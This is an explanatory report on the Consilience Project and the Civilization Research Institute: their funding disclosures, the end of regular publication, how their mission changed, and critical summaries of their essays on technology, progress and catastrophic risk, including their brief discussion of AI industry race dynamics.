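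The promise to keep donors from influencing the articles is much harder to check. The project says it will refuse money from anyone who seeks such influence, and will investigate anyone who suggests a donation with conditions. It says it would rather "be smaller and do less with full integrity". Schmachtenberger made the same point to Rutt more crudely, using the example of a donor who wanted the project to praise the donor's organisation.

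The available evidence fits the promise. The Bloomfield and NoVo grants were for "general support", and Yavanna's was unrestricted, so CRI could decide how to use them. At the end of 2022, CRI held no funds that donors had restricted to a particular purpose.

However, a donor can have influence without setting conditions. A charity that gets half its income from one foundation has a reason to avoid upsetting it, even if the foundation never mentions an article. There is no sign that this happened with NoVo, but the About page names no donors, so readers can't look for conflicts of interest themselves. This is an odd omission for a project that taught readers to ask who had paid for a claim. Burja wanted the team to check its sources, and readers who wanted to check CRI in the same way would need to know its funders.

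The project also promised to publish its annual returns on its website and on GuideStar, a public database of nonprofits. The older About page said the 2020 return would be posted in November 2021 and linked to CRI's request for more time to file it. The current page repeats the general promise but gives no figures.

It also says that CRI's finances are "publicly available on the FCC website". The FCC is the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms. Charities file their tax returns with the IRS, the US tax authority, which makes them public. The mistake is almost certainly innocent, but it sends anyone who wants to check CRI's accounts to the wrong agency.

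## What has happened since regular publication stopped?

Regular publication ended in mid-2022. *The Endgames of Bad Faith Communication* came out that February. The last known essay before the break was *Technology is Not Values Neutral*, which the reading recommendation site upcarta dates to 26 June. A gap of two years followed. According to the Second Renaissance directory, the project's dates are 2021 to 2022, and its newest content in February 2024 was still from 2022.

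The Consilience Project says on its About page that it no longer releases articles "at a regular cadence" but will publish related content "at varying intervals". The page gives no reason for the change and doesn't mention the founders' plan to close the project after five years. CRI's own spending kept rising through 2024.

The next article, *Development in Progress*, appeared on 16 July 2024. A French translation, *Le développement en marche*, carries the same date, and a revised English version followed in August. *Development in Progress* was still the top item on The Consilience Project's front page in August 2026. CRI published a paper, *Reality Check*, under its own name in January 2025.

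### *Technology is Not Values Neutral*

In this essay, the Consilience Project argues that technologies change what people value, whether or not their designers intended it. For example, once people could weigh themselves at home on a bathroom scale, many came to treat weight as the main measure of health, although blood pressure and blood chemistry are better guides. The project calls the usual approach "nihilistic design", in which engineers treat a tool as neutral and leave the ethics to its users. It instead proposes "axiological design" (axiology is the philosophical study of value), in which designers would treat a tool's likely effects on minds and relationships as constraints from the start.

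A technology's effects are hard to predict. The essay traces changes in religion and in the relative standing of men and women back to the plough, and says the plough's first users could not have foreseen them. A designer who takes values seriously may be no better at predicting the effects of a new tool. According to The Consilience Project's *Ending Nihilistic Design*, Stein and Rutt discussed this problem and monitoring in an hour-long interview. Monitoring would help, but according to the essay, people can become so dependent on a technology that giving it up puts them at a disadvantage.

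The discussion of AI is little more than a sentence long. The project thought generative AI could either fill the world with deepfakes and destroy shared knowledge, or give people summaries of the world's information tailored to their needs. It expected the outcome to depend mainly on design, but also on law and culture.

### *Development in Progress*

The 2024 article is far longer, at about 200,000 characters, the length of a short book. The Consilience Project argues that the usual idea of progress is immature because it counts a technology's benefits and ignores most of its side effects. It defines a change as progress only if the people responsible have identified its side effects and dealt with them "as far as reasonably possible".

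The opening example is leaded petrol. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. The lead also damaged children's brains, and the last country to ban leaded petrol for cars did so only in 2021.

The main case study, on the Haber-Bosch process, is harder to judge. The process takes nitrogen from the air to make ammonia for fertiliser. The project accepts that this largely freed people from famine, and that almost two-fifths of the world's population would not exist without it. But it also lists many harms to soil, water and health, and recommends regenerative farming, which rebuilds soil with methods such as composting, crop rotation and managed grazing. It gives no yield figures where it makes that case, so a reader can't tell whether regenerative farming would feed everyone who now depends on Haber-Bosch.

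The article also offers designers a procedure called "yellow teaming", in which a team looks for the damage a plan could do even if it succeeded, rather than attacking the plan to find out how it could fail, as a red team does. Team members ask who would gain power, what rivals would build in response, and which existing habits or skills would disappear. These questions are useful, but a team could answer them all carefully and still miss the most important effect.

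AI is more prominent here than in the 2022 essay. The project calls the hope that a superintelligence will solve humanity's problems "deeply seductive". It also criticises accelerationists, who want faster innovation to shorten present suffering, for not explaining how to stop new solutions from causing worse problems. It does not want people to give up advanced technology, partly because groups that did so would lose power to those that kept it.

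The article is unsigned, but Schmachtenberger presented it before publication on The Great Simplification, a podcast hosted by Nate Hagens, who studies energy and the economy. According to the notes for the episode, *Moving from Naive to Authentic Progress*, the full paper would appear on the project's website. P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Dark Sides of Progress* reproduces a description of the episode that calls him a co-author, so his involvement was again public despite the collective attribution.

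Friends of the project helped publicise both essays. On The Jim Rutt Show's *Zak Stein on Ending Nihilistic Design*, Rutt disclosed his role as an adviser to the project. Alex Randall, one of the project's editors, discussed the 2024 article with Jenny Stefanotti on Denizen's *Redefining Progress*, and Stefanotti introduced the project as a partner organisation. Rutt, Hagens and Stefanotti are all among the many people named on the 2021 About page.

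### How the mission changed

In the 2021 version of its About page, The Consilience Project promised to outline how institutions must change "if free, open, non-authoritarian societies are to survive". It wanted to guide "decision-makers and leaders", and its primary aim was to explain the metacrisis so that "comprehensive solutions" would become possible. According to CRI's programme description, which Cause IQ reproduces, the papers were meant to help bring about new forms of governance and were intended for people in a position to design future systems.

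By 2024 the project had rewritten the page. The project now says it was founded to address problems with public sensemaking, and offers readers "a set of frames for making sense of our world system". The change may date from 2023, since a personal website's entry for Schmachtenberger (2023), dated 6 December, has the newer wording, though the site's owner could have updated the entry later.

In two substantive changes, the project has dropped its promise to outline new institutions and its special emphasis on leaders. It now mainly offers to help people understand the world, which is closer to its 2020 media-literacy plan than to its 2021 mission.

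The Consilience Project's definition of the metacrisis has also changed. In 2021 the word meant the interlocking problems themselves, and the project wrote of the underlying drivers of "each one". The current definition adds "the common underlying dynamics that give rise to them", which means that problems such as climate change and political polarisation must share some causes, while the 2021 definition allowed their causes to be separate.

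CRI's own mission has changed mostly in wording. The Second Renaissance directory quotes an earlier description in which CRI aimed at "reducing systemic fragility and advancing new forms of governance and coordination". CRI's current focus is "preventing civilizational risks and improving social coordination". The current description omits new forms of governance, and CRI has added the aim of supporting "genuine progress", the subject of the 2024 article.

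### CRI's other work

Besides its talks and advisory work, CRI ran a research programme on catastrophic risk. Its researchers published some papers on blogs, circulated others privately, and experimented with designs for alternative forms of governance.

Cause IQ's summary gives no dates for this work, so it doesn't show whether CRI moved people or money to the work when regular publication stopped. The public could see only a small part of the results. The Consilience Project published one known new article in 2024, the year of CRI's large deficit.

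### *Reality Check*

The Civilization Research Institute's bleakest public statement is *Reality Check*, dated 30 January 2025, which contains about 20 pages of argument and many more of charts and notes. Its main claim is that history offers no precedent for a strategy capable of preventing the catastrophes humanity now faces. It also makes the stronger claim that humanity's best efforts to solve its problems have done more harm than good.

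The first kind of evidence compares effort with results. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) helped start the modern environmental movement, which won new laws, new agencies and a lot of funding. Yet pesticide use has risen almost every year, and the number of ocean dead zones has grown from 10 in 1960 to more than 500. Fossil fuel use has also kept rising, despite more than a trillion dollars a year in climate funding.

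CRI then lists solutions that backfired. Demand for biofuels led farmers to turn wild land into fields. Nuclear treaties shifted the arms race from the number of warheads to the missiles that carry them. The Civil Rights Movement prompted the FBI to improve its surveillance. CRI compares this to a vaccine, because the activists' challenge left the authorities better prepared for the next one.

AI companies are another example. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit to guard against the risks of market-driven AI, but it became a company racing to build the technology. People who left because of that change founded Anthropic to work on safety. Anthropic then took money from Google and Amazon and joined the race.

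CRI does accept some successes. It gives the most praise to the campaign against Guinea worm, a parasite people catch from dirty water. (CRI calls the disease eradicated, although a few people still caught it in 2024.) Education, simple filters and hygiene were enough, and no powerful industry stood to lose. CRI concludes that problems are easier to solve when the solution doesn't threaten anyone's profits or power, and that solutions to the largest risks do threaten them.

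The ozone layer is a difficult case for this theory. Governments banned CFCs, the gases that were destroying it, even though the chemical company DuPont made money from them and resisted action for decades. CRI discounts this success because DuPont agreed only once it had patented substitutes, and because the newest substitutes warm the climate. But in 2016 governments agreed to phase down those substitutes too. The ban looks like at least a partial precedent, because an international agreement overcame a powerful company's resistance and governments later addressed its side effects.

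More generally, the comparisons of effort with results show that a problem got worse, but not that the effort to solve it failed. Fossil fuel use might have grown faster without wind and solar power, so to support its argument CRI would need to estimate what would have happened without such efforts. CRI acknowledges in a closing note that it chose its examples to illustrate its view and that many charts show improvement. It maintains that none of these trends meaningfully counters its argument, but it doesn't examine them.

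Measuring extreme poverty by the number of people or by their share of the population leads to very different conclusions. CRI and *Development in Progress* both say that roughly as many people live in extreme poverty today as in 1800. But the world's population has grown from about 1 billion to more than 8 billion since then. If the number of extremely poor people is unchanged, their share of the population has fallen by more than 85%, and about 7 billion more people live above the line. The remaining poverty still causes vast suffering, but the unchanged number is weak evidence that attempts to reduce poverty have failed.

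These objections weaken the main claim less than the stronger one. Nobody has ever reorganised a global industrial civilisation against the wishes of its most powerful members, but that doesn't show that it can't be done, or that smaller reforms aren't worth having. CRI offers no plan of its own. It argues that a detailed one could not exist because conditions keep changing, and asks readers to pause before acting. But it was working on an outline of "an ecosystem of projects" that might come close to being enough.

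The paper has some academic readers. The Living Institutions Project at Aalto University in Finland, which explores institutions as living systems, hosts a copy on its website. Under *Resources*, the project lists the paper first among works that shaped its thinking and says it sets "the bar" for the project's own inquiry. The short entry endorses the paper's account of how innovation has destabilised society but does not examine the evidence.

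### Schmachtenberger and others on AI

In 2023 Schmachtenberger and Hagens recorded a long conversation called *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*. In organism.earth's *All quotes from Daniel Schmachtenberger*, he asks whether new technologies would still count as progress if people considered everyone affected, including future generations and other species. The 2024 article raises much the same question.

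*Metacrisis*, an overview on the Substack newsletter The Wider Angle, summarises his argument about AI companies. The first company to release a powerful product can win a large share of the market, so each has a financial reason to hurry and neglect safety. A company with a wiser culture would lose customers to a faster rival, so changing attitudes inside one company would achieve little unless the competition changed as well. The argument depends on a company losing more through caution than it gains from being trusted. That may not be true when its customers are organisations such as banks and hospitals, which have strong reasons to avoid unreliable systems.

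Other members have related interests. Andrea Owe, a researcher and editor for the project, lists AI ethics as a field of expertise. *Reality Check*, which reflects CRI's institutional view, calls AI the most dangerous technology in history and says eight of the world's eleven most valuable companies are racing to dominate it.

### Outside reception

Outsiders seem to have paid more attention to Schmachtenberger and the idea of the metacrisis than to the project's articles. According to the overview in *Metacrisis*, his video interviews have drawn hundreds of thousands of views. The word "metacrisis" predates the project and appeared in a similar sense in a 2011 paper on innovation. The overview divides writers on the subject into those who emphasise economic and structural causes, including Schmachtenberger, and those who emphasise culture and psychology, including Stein, another of the project's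 leading thinkers.

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, might have been a natural audience, since many of them worry about human extinction. Around 2023 one of them asked others online why they had hardly discussed the Consilience Project or Schmachtenberger. One person, who was suspicious of the idea of a metacrisis, replied that perhaps nobody had looked into the work properly, and that people would read a good review. Another had looked for a written introduction and found mainly videos and essays on particular issues.

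One sceptic made a more specific objection, asking for clear problems paired with clear solutions, good evidence and a way to tell whether each solution was working. A new voting method would meet that standard, unlike a call to rethink the meaning of money. A defender of the metacrisis idea replied that interventions which look effective on their own may achieve nothing if the larger system is failing. Another sceptic accepted that possibility but still asked what people should do that they weren't already doing.
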